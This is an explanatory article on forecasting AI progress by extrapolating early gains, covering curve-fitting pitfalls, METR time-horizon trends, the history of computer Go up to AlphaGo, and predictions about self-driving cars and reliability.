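# Extrapolating progress from early gains in machine learning training methods

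## How early gains are turned into a date

A new machine learning training method often improves results quickly in its first months. Forecasters then measure the gap between current results and a goal, such as a human expert's score, and estimate when the method will close it. Some of these forecasts have been close to the right date, while others have been years too early or too late.

A model is a program that learns, and it consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means adjusting them. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train or run a model. Compute budgets range over many orders of magnitude, so forecasters count in tenfolds. An increase from 1 to 100, for example, is two tenfolds.

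A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 44 percent on MMLU in 2020, and several leading models scored over 86 percent by 2024. Human experts score roughly 90 percent. If the forecast's target is the expert score, the gap shrank from about 46 points to about 4 between 2020 and 2024.

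Language models usually learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. Researchers track progress in this stage with the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Developers often add a stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A recipe is the fixed combination of method, data and settings used to train a series of models. A trend measured on one recipe may not carry over to another.

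### Four links between a gain and a date

An early gain is the improvement that a method brings in its first applications, before anyone has scaled it up or tested it widely. Getting from there to a date takes four assumptions:

1. The measure stands for the target. A forecaster who cares about whether a model can do a programmer's job has to plot something countable, usually a benchmark score, and assume that the two arrive together.
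2. The early points fix a curve. A handful of measurements has to determine the shape of what follows as well as the present slope.
3. The inputs on that curve keep growing. Most curves relate performance to compute or data, and somebody has to pay for the next tenfold.
4. The method stays the same, or its successor does no worse. Otherwise the curve describes a recipe that nobody uses any more.

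Many forecasts plot performance against time instead of compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into one capability scale, found that leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, and projected a further 1.65 units by October 2028. They called the forecast naive and warned that it would fail if the causes of the trend changed, for instance if AI systems began to speed up AI research. A forecast of this kind still depends on assumptions about inputs and method, but they are implicit in the slope.

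### Three curve shapes

Most of the forecasting uses one of three formulas. In each, $C$ is compute.

A log-linear trend is a straight line on a chart whose horizontal axis counts tenfolds:

$$S(C) = a + b \log_{10} C$$

Here $S$ is the score, $a$ is the score at a compute of 1, and $b$ is the number of points added by each tenfold increase in compute. Dividing the gap between the current score and the target by $b$ gives the number of tenfold increases still needed. The line has no ceiling (a level that a curve approaches but never passes), so it must eventually fail on a test marked out of 100. A forecaster who uses it assumes that scores will reach the target before the gain from each tenfold increase starts to shrink.

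Researchers usually describe pretraining loss with a power law that has an irreducible floor:

$$L(C) = E + D\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$E$ is the floor, the loss that no amount of compute removes. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by $10^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, that part shrinks by about 11 percent. A formula like this, fitted to one training recipe, is called a scaling law. For a score, which rises with compute, the law becomes $S(C) = A - D\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $A$ is the ceiling.

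The third shape is a saturating curve, often called a sigmoid or S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used this version for RL:

$$S(C) = S_0 + \frac{A - S_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$S_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which half of the total gain has been reached, and $B$ sets the steepness. Far beyond $C_{\text{mid}}$, this formula approaches the power law with the same ceiling, so the two curves differ mainly in the early and middle stretches, where forecasters have their data.

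### An invented example

Suppose the target is 70 on a test marked out of 100, and a new method scores 10, 22 and 34 with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. On a log-linear trend, each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, so the method would gain the remaining 36 points after three more such increases, at 100,000 units.

A saturating curve that starts at zero and has a ceiling of 100 ($B = 1/3$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 620$) passes within two points of every measurement and reaches 70 after about 1.9 more tenfold increases. A saturating curve with a ceiling of 55 ($B = 0.43$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 30$) fits better, staying within one point of every measurement, but it never reaches 70. The shape of the curve matters as well as its ceiling. A power law with a ceiling of 100 ($D = 90.4$, $\alpha = 0.0674$) also stays within one point of every measurement, but it takes about 5.1 more tenfold increases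 to reach 70.

| Compute | Measured | Log-linear | Saturating, ceiling 100 | Saturating, ceiling 55 | Power law, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 22 | 22 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 22.6 |
| 100 | 34 | 34 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| 1,000 | | 46 | 54 | 45 | 43 |
| 10,000 | | 58 | 72 | 51 | 51 |
| 100,000 | | 70 | 84 | 53 | 58 |

If the scores carry an error of a point or two, the three measurements are not enough to tell these curves apart. One more run at ten times the compute would only partly help. A score of about 45 would rule out the fastest curve, but the log-linear trend and the curve that never reaches the target are only one point apart at that scale. Separating them by seven points would take another tenfold increase in compute.

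### Why early points rarely fix the ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the difficulty with the equation behind the simplest saturating curve, the logistic:

$$y'(t) = k\,y(t)\left(1 - \frac{y(t)}{A}\right)$$

Growth equals a rate $k$, times the present level $y$, times a braking factor that shrinks as $y$ nears the ceiling $A$. While $y$ is far below $A$, the braking factor is close to 1 and the curve is practically an exponential with growth rate $k$. Even at a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only a tenth slower than it would be without the braking factor, and a little noise can hide that difference. Early data therefore give a good estimate of $k$ but almost no information about $A$, while the reverse is true of late data. The same reasoning applies to a curve that saturates with compute, with the logarithm of compute in place of time.

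Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Below that level, even unlimited perfect measurements would not distinguish a curve about to stall from one with a ceiling ten times as high.

They also ran a small test, estimating the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points, all from before the turning point. The true ceiling was 1. Over 500 trials, the estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate in advance. Knowing something about the process clearly helps, but the averages make the method look somewhat better than it is. The estimates started from the assumption that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer, and any single estimate is much less certain than an average of 500.

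When the data don't determine the ceiling, fitting software still returns one, and it tends to be too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, notes that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure permits, and that noisier data make this worse. In the invented example, the best fit to 10, 22 and 34 among saturating curves that start at zero has a ceiling of 44, ten points above the latest score. That curve passes exactly through all three points, but so does the straight line, which closes the gap in three more tenfold increases.

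A real dispute from early 2026 has much the same form. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a saturating curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and put its turning point at 6 June 2025. Their curve's squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They conceded that the comparison was unfair, because METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon and they had fitted the horizon itself.

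The logistic curve fitted by Ge and colleagues turns in mid-2025, when the longest horizons were around two hours. A logistic curve turns at half its ceiling, so theirs implied a ceiling of about four hours. Their paper is dated 9 February 2026. Eleven days later, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower end was above the implied ceiling. Ge and colleagues offered their fit as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and their broader point still holds that a good fit to an exponential doesn't rule out a plateau. But their own curve is a fairly clear case of a ceiling set too low. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the general reason for not fitting a logistic to such data, which is that small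 differences on the left side of the curve produce wildly different ceilings.

Power laws have the same weakness at the floor. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to language models of 4 to 34 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Their repeated estimates agreed near the data, and the laws extrapolated well across about one order of magnitude. Further out, the forecasts depended mostly on the estimated floor, which varied widely from sample to sample. They concluded that the estimated floor is unreliable until the curve has begun to flatten. A wrong floor also distorts the estimated exponent, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

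Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much the predictions of equally good fits can differ. On synthetic data, they compared two power laws whose fitting error was within 1 percent of the best possible. At 300 times the range of the data, the two estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6, which is about three years if compute grows fourfold a year. On four published sets of training runs, fits at least as good as the one the standard procedure returns gave estimates that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread comes from the standard procedure's failure to find the best fit, and better software would narrow it. The synthetic result is more worrying because both fits were already near the optimum.

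The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which fits the curve to the early points only and compares its predictions with later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ranks candidate curves by how well they predict held-out data. The test can expose a bad curve, but it checks the curve only as far as the later points. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that the uncertainty in a power-law forecast widens with every further tenfold increase, even if the floor is known exactly, so a curve that has correctly predicted one tenfold increase is still weak evidence about the third.

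### From compute to a date

A curve in compute yields a number of tenfolds. Turning that into time takes a growth rate. If compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, then $n$ tenfolds take

$$\frac{n}{\log_{10} g} \text{ years.}$$

On the log-linear trend in the invented example, closing the gap takes three more tenfold increases. If the developers have been making one every four months, which is a thousandfold increase a year, they will close the gap in one year at that pace.

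Growth like that is easy only while the runs are small. A developer with a large budget can afford to go from 1 to 10 to 100, but each further tenfold increase costs roughly ten times as much as the last, and eventually the runs use all the developer's hardware. Suppose this happens after one more tenfold increase, and that compute then grows only as fast as the developer can buy hardware, at fourfold a year. The first increase still takes four months, but the other two now take 20 months each. The gap closes after about 3.7 years, nearly four times as long as forecast, even though the curve was right.

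The choice of curve matters about as much. At a constant tenfold increase every four months, the saturating curve with a ceiling of 100 reaches the target in under eight months, and the power law reaches it in about 20 months.

Some uncertainties affect the forecast date less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reworked METR's time-horizon data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is about 1.2 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the error moves a forecast date by about five months.

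A forecast date can depend heavily on assumptions about how the growth rate will change. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) discusses a forecasting model in which each doubling of the time horizon may come more easily than the one before. One parameter sets how much easier each doubling gets, and there is little data on it. Varying this parameter moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

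Ge and colleagues suggest that a long exponential may be a stack of saturating curves, in which each new method takes off as the previous one flattens. They split METR's time-horizon trend into a part due to base models, which they estimate began to slow in November 2024, and a part due to training models to reason, which they expected to slow from June 2026. On this view, anyone who extends the exponential is implicitly predicting further breakthroughs. The split is speculative and rests on few data points. The predicted plateau has also not appeared so far. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's trend was unbroken in November 2026.

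A successor method can also improve faster than the old curve implied. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works tolerably for tasks that models can already do at some minimal level and badly for tasks they cannot do at all. Erdil's example is a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. It omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering, so a forecaster extrapolating from that year's abilities would have had no trend to extend for any of them.

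### Three ways to be wrong

A forecast date can be too early if progress slows before reaching the target or if spending on compute slows. Forecasters who extend a straight line are the most likely to make this error. Critics call the underlying assumption, that an encouraging start will lead to eventual success, the first-step fallacy.

The extrapolated date can also be too late, either because the fit places the ceiling too low or because new methods speed up progress. On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, Cotra forecast the longest it would have measured by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and gave a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came out the following month, and by early March Cotra was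 calling the forecast much too conservative. According to Faisal, the best models in November could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. METR had changed its task suite by then, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Cotra's median was evidently too low.

The remaining error is to forecast the measure correctly but be wrong about the target. This is harder to notice because the forecast matches the chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), covered work that calls for judgment as well as tasks that a program can check. Models did poorly on the judgment work. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's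 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast of week-long tasks by the end of 2026 would have been correct, but it would have been wrong to conclude that models could do a week of a researcher's job.

METR had warned about this reading of its chart. In the January note, it estimated that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and pointed out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while most projects that take a person months involve other people. None of the tasks in the suite at that time included an exchange with a person, so METR could not say whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace an employee for three years.

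## Computer Go: search gains, slow forecasts and AlphaGo

Programs that play the board game Go improved quickly after 2006, when developers adopted a new search method. Several people estimated when a program would beat the best human players, with dates ranging from 2015 to 2035. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the strongest players in March 2016, but it combined search with trained neural networks, which few earlier Go programs had used.

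In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. In an uneven match, the weaker player starts with extra stones, and the size of this handicap roughly measures the difference in strength. Researchers also use Elo ratings, in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four.

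### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Chess programs look several moves ahead and score the positions they find, largely by adding up the values of the pieces. This works badly in Go. A player can have more than 250 possible moves, and the worth of a stone depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture it. Monte Carlo tree search avoids the scoring problem by finishing the game with random moves, many times over, and counting the wins. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, describe the method as they used it in their own program, Fuego. The program repeats four steps:

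1. Choose a line of play. Starting from the current position, the program follows a promising sequence of moves through the tree of positions it has already examined.
2. Extend it. At the end of that sequence, the program adds one new position to the tree.
3. Play out the game. From there it makes random legal moves for both sides until one of them wins.
4. Pass the result back. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position along the line.

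The first step has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the program has hardly tried. A rule published by Kocsis and Szepesvári in September 2006 picks the move with the highest value of

$$\frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of playouts that began with the move, $w$ is how many of them it won, $N$ is the total number of playouts from that position, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. Suppose one move has won 60 playouts out of 100 and the only alternative has won 4 out of 10. With $c = 1$, their values are 0.82 and 1.09, so the program tries the second move next, despite its worse record. When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most wins, because a move that has won 65,000 of 100,000 playouts is a safer choice than one that has won 7 of 10.

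All of this is search rather than training. The program does its computation during the game and learns nothing it can use in the next one. The case belongs here because people extrapolated the gains from search much as others later extrapolated those from training methods, and because a training method then closed the gap.

### The rise and the slowdown

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected several records of Go programs' strength and found that the programs had improved by about one stone a year over three decades. But progress was uneven. In 1998, 1999 and 2000, each year's leading program took a nine-stone handicap against trainee professionals and lost every game. The new search method seems to have ended a long stall.

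The program Zen shows the pace afterwards. On KGS, an internet Go server, it ranked 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in early 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012). Programs also needed fewer and fewer stones to beat professionals. computer-go.info, a site that lists matches between people and programs, gives these first wins at each handicap on the full-sized board:

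| Handicap | First win | Program | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 stones | August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan |
| 8 stones | September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan |
| 7 stones | December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan |
| 6 stones | February 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan |
| 5 stones | August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan |
| 4 stones | March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan |
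| 3 stones | March 2016 | Zen | Koichi Kobayashi, 9 dan |

The opponents vary in strength and a single game is weak evidence, but the four-year wait after March 2012 is clear. In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues also thought that progress had slowed over the previous few years.

Go players had expected faster progress. In a March 2012 forum thread, *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), one player calculated that a program would reach 7 dan that September if improvement stayed steady. In the thread's poll, which closed in April, 24 of 27 voters expected a program to hold 7 dan consistently within three years. The earliest 7-dan ranking that *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) mentions is from January 2016, when Zen briefly held the rank, reportedly because of neural networks.

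Grace estimated that hardware was responsible for around half of all progress, and that each doubling of compute added about 100 Elo points, with the gain shrinking as compute grew. Better software could also greatly improve play. MoGo ran on 3,200 processor cores when it won with a nine-stone handicap in 2008, while Zen ran on 22 when it won with a four-stone handicap in 2012.

### What the forecasts rested on

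In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). The early gains from tree search made such views rarer. In 2014, Schaeffer said that a computer could plausibly beat the best players soon. Ten years earlier, he had thought it would not happen in his lifetime.

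The most detailed forecast came from Hsu (2007), the chief engineer of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. *Cracking Go* predicted a Go machine of world-champion level within ten years. The machine would reuse Deep Blue's method of examining every continuation to a fixed depth. Pruning would keep the tree of moves manageable, and it would store its conclusions about which groups of stones were safe so that it didn't have to work them out again. Hsu expected the hardware to be a million times faster than Deep Blue, the product of hundredfold gains from better chips, from running 480 of them in parallel, and from ten more years of progress in chipmaking.

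Hsu's date was very nearly right, but nobody reached the target by the method he proposed. *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a reply to his article, objected that working out which stones will survive is as hard as the original problem, and called Monte Carlo methods the most promising direction. Hsu had written that those methods would not play a significant role in beating the best players, but they did, as part of AlphaGo. The accuracy of his date is therefore little evidence that his reasoning was sound.

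David Levy, a chess master, had correctly predicted that a program would first win a match against a reigning world chess champion in 1997. His date for Go was about 2035. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he gives two reasons: Go has so many possible moves, and strong players can't explain their judgments. Experts say that one side has "better shape" but can't define it, and Levy didn't see how programmers could make rapid progress without learning this from them. This was a reasonable worry about programs whose knowledge people had to write by hand.

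Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, gave the forecast that people later quoted most. In March 2014, Crazy Stone beat a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap, the same handicap Zen had two years earlier. Asked after the match when a machine would win without a handicap, Coulom answered "I think maybe ten years" and added that he disliked making predictions. His answer was not based on a calculation. *The Mystery of Go*, a May 2014 blog post, reproduces the exchange from WIRED.

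Brundage reports two shorter estimates. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted a superhuman program in four years. In 2015, Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, predicted one within five years.

### What AlphaGo added

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo's first win over a professional as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two kinds of neural network.

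The first, a policy network, takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move. DeepMind trained it to predict expert players' moves in games from KGS, then improved a copy through reinforcement learning by having it play against itself. Silver and colleagues explain that this second stage changes the goal from predicting moves accurately to winning games. The other, a value network, learned from these self-play games to predict the winner from a position. During a game, the search concentrated on moves that the policy network rated as likely and judged positions using both the value network and playouts. This dealt with Levy's difficulty, since the networks could learn experts' judgment from examples without anyone having to put it into words.

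In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, by 5 games to 0, though Fan Hui won two of five informal games with less time per move. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional and one of the best players in the world, by 4 to 1. In May 2017, it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by 3 to 0. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017 because of that match. Yamashita's forecast was one or two years early and Coulom's was seven or eight years late, depending on whether the 2016 or 2017 match is used as the milestone.

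### How surprising was it?

The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Brundage argued that the program looked like less of a jump after adjusting for hardware, data and effort. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which Brundage believed was far more computing power than any earlier Go program had used. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2200 Elo on the smallest hardware setup to well over 3000 on the largest. On 48 CPUs and one GPU, it led Crazy Stone and Zen by roughly 300 points, which Brundage considered slight.

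These numbers support a good part of the argument. Going from 1 GPU to 280 is about eight doublings, so AlphaGo gained roughly 100 Elo points per doubling, close to Grace's figure for the older programs. DeepMind simply used much more hardware. The comparison is rough because the number of CPUs also rose.

Hardware can't be the whole explanation, though. MoGo ran on 3,200 cores in 2008, more than the 1,202 CPUs that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui. AlphaGo also had GPUs, which are mainly useful for running neural networks. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reports that a single-machine version won 499 of 500 games against the best other programs, and beat them even after giving them four free moves. At Grace's rate of a stone a year, that handicap is worth about four years of progress. Brundage also notes that AlphaGo without tree search outplayed every existing program that used it.

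The evidence is mixed on how much AlphaGo's strength depended on a larger effort. Fifteen to twenty people worked on it, whereas individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of its predecessors. One or two researchers at Facebook had built darkforest, which also used neural networks and gained two or three dan within a few months. This suggests the method worked without a large team. But darkforest had only reached a solid 5 dan, the rank Zen had held in 2012, so without DeepMind's extra people and machines, play at AlphaGo's level would probably have come some years later.

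Brundage also made a forecast by extrapolating from the new method itself. DeepMind's tests allowed two seconds a move. Brundage extended the relationship between GPUs and Elo to about five minutes a move, or 150 times as much computation, and predicted a rating of about 3500, roughly the same as Lee Sedol's. AlphaGo won the match, as Brundage had thought likely. The result doesn't cleanly test the extrapolation, because DeepMind had improved the program in the intervening months.

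### What tree search alone implied

A forecaster with only the tree-search record could have predicted roughly when programs would match professionals. Programs' handicap against professionals fell from nine stones to four between August 2008 and March 2012, or one stone every 8.6 months. At that rate, they would have played on even terms by early 2015, less than a year before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Yamashita's 2011 extrapolation gave a similar date.

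But programs based on tree search fell behind that trend almost immediately. By May 2014 they were still at four stones, and the average pace since 2008 had dropped to one stone every 14 months, which moves the forecast date to the end of 2018. A forecaster who used only the two most recent years would have found no progress. The extrapolation became less accurate as more data came in, and the early version looks good only because a different method made up for the slowdown. Brundage concedes that the slowdown would probably have led Yamashita to revise the forecast.

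Elo ratings make the remaining gap look larger. Crazy Stone and Zen were rated roughly 1900 on DeepMind's scale, about 1,600 points below Lee Sedol. Tree search would have needed about 16 years to close that gap if computing power doubled every two years, each doubling added 100 points, and software improvements added as much again. It would have needed longer if the gains kept shrinking. Thompson and colleagues found a smaller gain from compute across the history of computer Go, about 246 points for each tenfold increase, or 74 per doubling.

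Against that range, Coulom's ten years was a sensible estimate for tree search. It was wrong because the method changed, as also happened with some later forecasts of mathematics scores. A sign of the change came about nine months after Coulom spoke. In December 2014, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a neural network on professional games, and it beat the traditional program GNU Go in 86 percent of games without any search. GNU Go was far weaker than Zen, so the result was not enough to forecast a date, but it was a reason to stop relying on the tree-search trend.

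## Driving and radiology: forecasts that machines would soon replace people

Neural networks made fast early progress at driving and at reading medical scans, and well-informed people predicted that machines would take over both tasks within a few years. Driving leaves much less room for error than Go, where AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol and still won the match. In the United States, a vehicle is in a police-reported crash only about once every 300,000 miles, so a car that completes 99 trips out of 100 without trouble is still far worse than a person. Reading medical scans allows more mistakes, but it is only part of a radiologist's job.

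### Learning to steer from examples

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) built ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van and was tiny by current standards. Waibel's lecture *ALVINN* describes an input image of 30 by 32 points, four units in the middle, and 30 outputs for different steering directions. Each unit also had one constant input, so the network had 961 × 4 + 5 × 30 = 3,994 parameters.

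Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version of the network on simulated pictures of roads and found that it could follow real roads under certain conditions. Two years later, Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, described a version that learned from a person's driving in under five minutes. For each camera image, training compared the network's steering with the driver's and adjusted the parameters to shrink the difference. A good driver seldom strays from the lane, so the images held almost no examples of recovering from a mistake. Pomerleau made some by shifting and rotating the images so that the van appeared off course, then working out the steering that would bring it back.

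### What the 1995 crossing measured

In July 1995, Pomerleau and Todd Jochem travelled 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan. *No Hands Across America* (Chhabra, 2026) reports that a computer steered for more than 98 percent of the journey. The computer ran RALPH, which Pomerleau had written in the first months of that year to replace ALVINN, according to the car magazine Jalopnik. CMU's Robotics Institute (2015) says the trip was meant to show that automated highway driving was practical and to collect data for improving RALPH.

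RALPH found the road in video images and chose a steering direction. According to *No Hands Across America!*, from CMU's Robotics Institute, the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves. The 98 percent therefore measures only steering, as a share of distance driven mostly on highways. The other 2 percent is 57 miles, which could have been one long stretch through a city or hundreds of brief corrections, and the percentage doesn't show how many corrections prevented a crash.

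Pomerleau's team was saying at the time that fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away, Pomerleau told Carnegie Mellon University in July 2015. Twenty years had passed by then, and he thought commercially available autonomous vehicles were still "probably five or 10 years" off.

### Forecasts of driverless cars

Company executives were usually more optimistic than Pomerleau. These are some of the best-known forecasts. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a driver.

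| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomerleau's team | 1995 | Fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years | No public driverless service by 2015 |
| Pomerleau | July 2015 | Commercially available in 5 to 10 years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | First robotaxi rides in June 2025, with supervisors |
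| Ford | August 2016 | Driverless cars for ride-hailing in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| General Motors | November 2017 | Robotaxis in dense cities in 2019 | GM stopped funding its robotaxi business, Cruise, in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | About 1,300 in December 2026 |

The carmakers' dates were partly business plans, announced to investors and competitors, so it's hard to know how much of the optimism was based on the technology. Pomerleau's 2015 range was the only one of these forecasts that proved correct, and only for a ride-hailing service in part of one metropolitan area, since nobody could buy a car that drove itself everywhere.

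Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gives a clearer example of extrapolating from an early gain. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled riding around Palo Alto in about 2014 in one of the cars that became Waymo's. The drive was perfect, and he concluded that the technology was very close.

One perfect drive is very weak evidence that a car is reliable. On a 10-mile route, a car that fails once every 10 miles on average would finish without a failure 37 percent of the time, and a car that fails once every 100 miles would do so 90 percent of the time. Both fail far too often to be used as driverless taxis.

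### The arithmetic of rare failures

To compare a machine with human drivers, a forecaster needs failures per mile for both. According to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and the police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That comes to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The rate of crashed vehicles is the right one for judging a single car. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed after 100 miles.

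The number of tenfold reductions in failure that remain is

$$n = \log_{10}\frac{\text{miles between human crashes}}{\text{miles between machine failures}}$$

If the researchers drove for a mile each time they took the wheel in 1995, they took over 57 times, or once every 50 miles. The table shows how far that is from human performance on three measures. The rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries are Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the areas where it operates.

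| Human event | Per million miles | Miles between events | Tenfold reductions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 3.3 | 300,000 | 3.8 |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 620,000 | 4.1 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 4.8 million | 5.0 |

The number of tenfold reductions needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If each takeover lasted 10 miles, the number falls by one. If only one takeover in a hundred prevented a crash, it falls by two more. The 98 percent figure is compatible with needing anywhere from one to five tenfold reductions, so it is almost useless for setting a date.

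Raising a success rate from 98 to 99.8 percent cuts the failure rate tenfold, and so does raising it from 99.8 to 99.98 percent. On a chart of percentages, these gains barely move the line and 98 looks nearly finished, so a forecaster might wrongly expect the last two points to take less time than the previous ten.

### Does every nine cost the same?

Karpathy explains the long wait as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99 percent has two, and so on. Karpathy told Patel that every nine takes the same amount of work, and that a working demonstration gets only the first nine. In five years at Tesla, the team got through perhaps two or three.

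If $p_0$ is the failure rate at the start, $W$ the total work done and $w$ the work needed for each nine, the claim is that

$$p = p_0 \times 10^{-W/w}$$

This method plots the logarithm of failures against effort as a straight line with no floor. At Tesla's pace, each nine, or tenfold reduction in failures, takes 1.7 to 2.5 years, so the 3.8 reductions in the table would take six to ten years. Counting from the 2014 demonstration gives a date between 2020 and 2024, roughly when Waymo's service began and spread. The starting failure rate is a guess, so this is a weak test of the method, but the result is far more realistic than Musk's two-year forecast.

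Developers don't publish how much work each improvement took, so outsiders can't check the claim directly. Their safety data can at least show whether failures keep falling. At about 56 million miles, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo later reported 92 percent fewer at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer at 220 million. By June 2026, the figure was 95 percent at 271 million miles.

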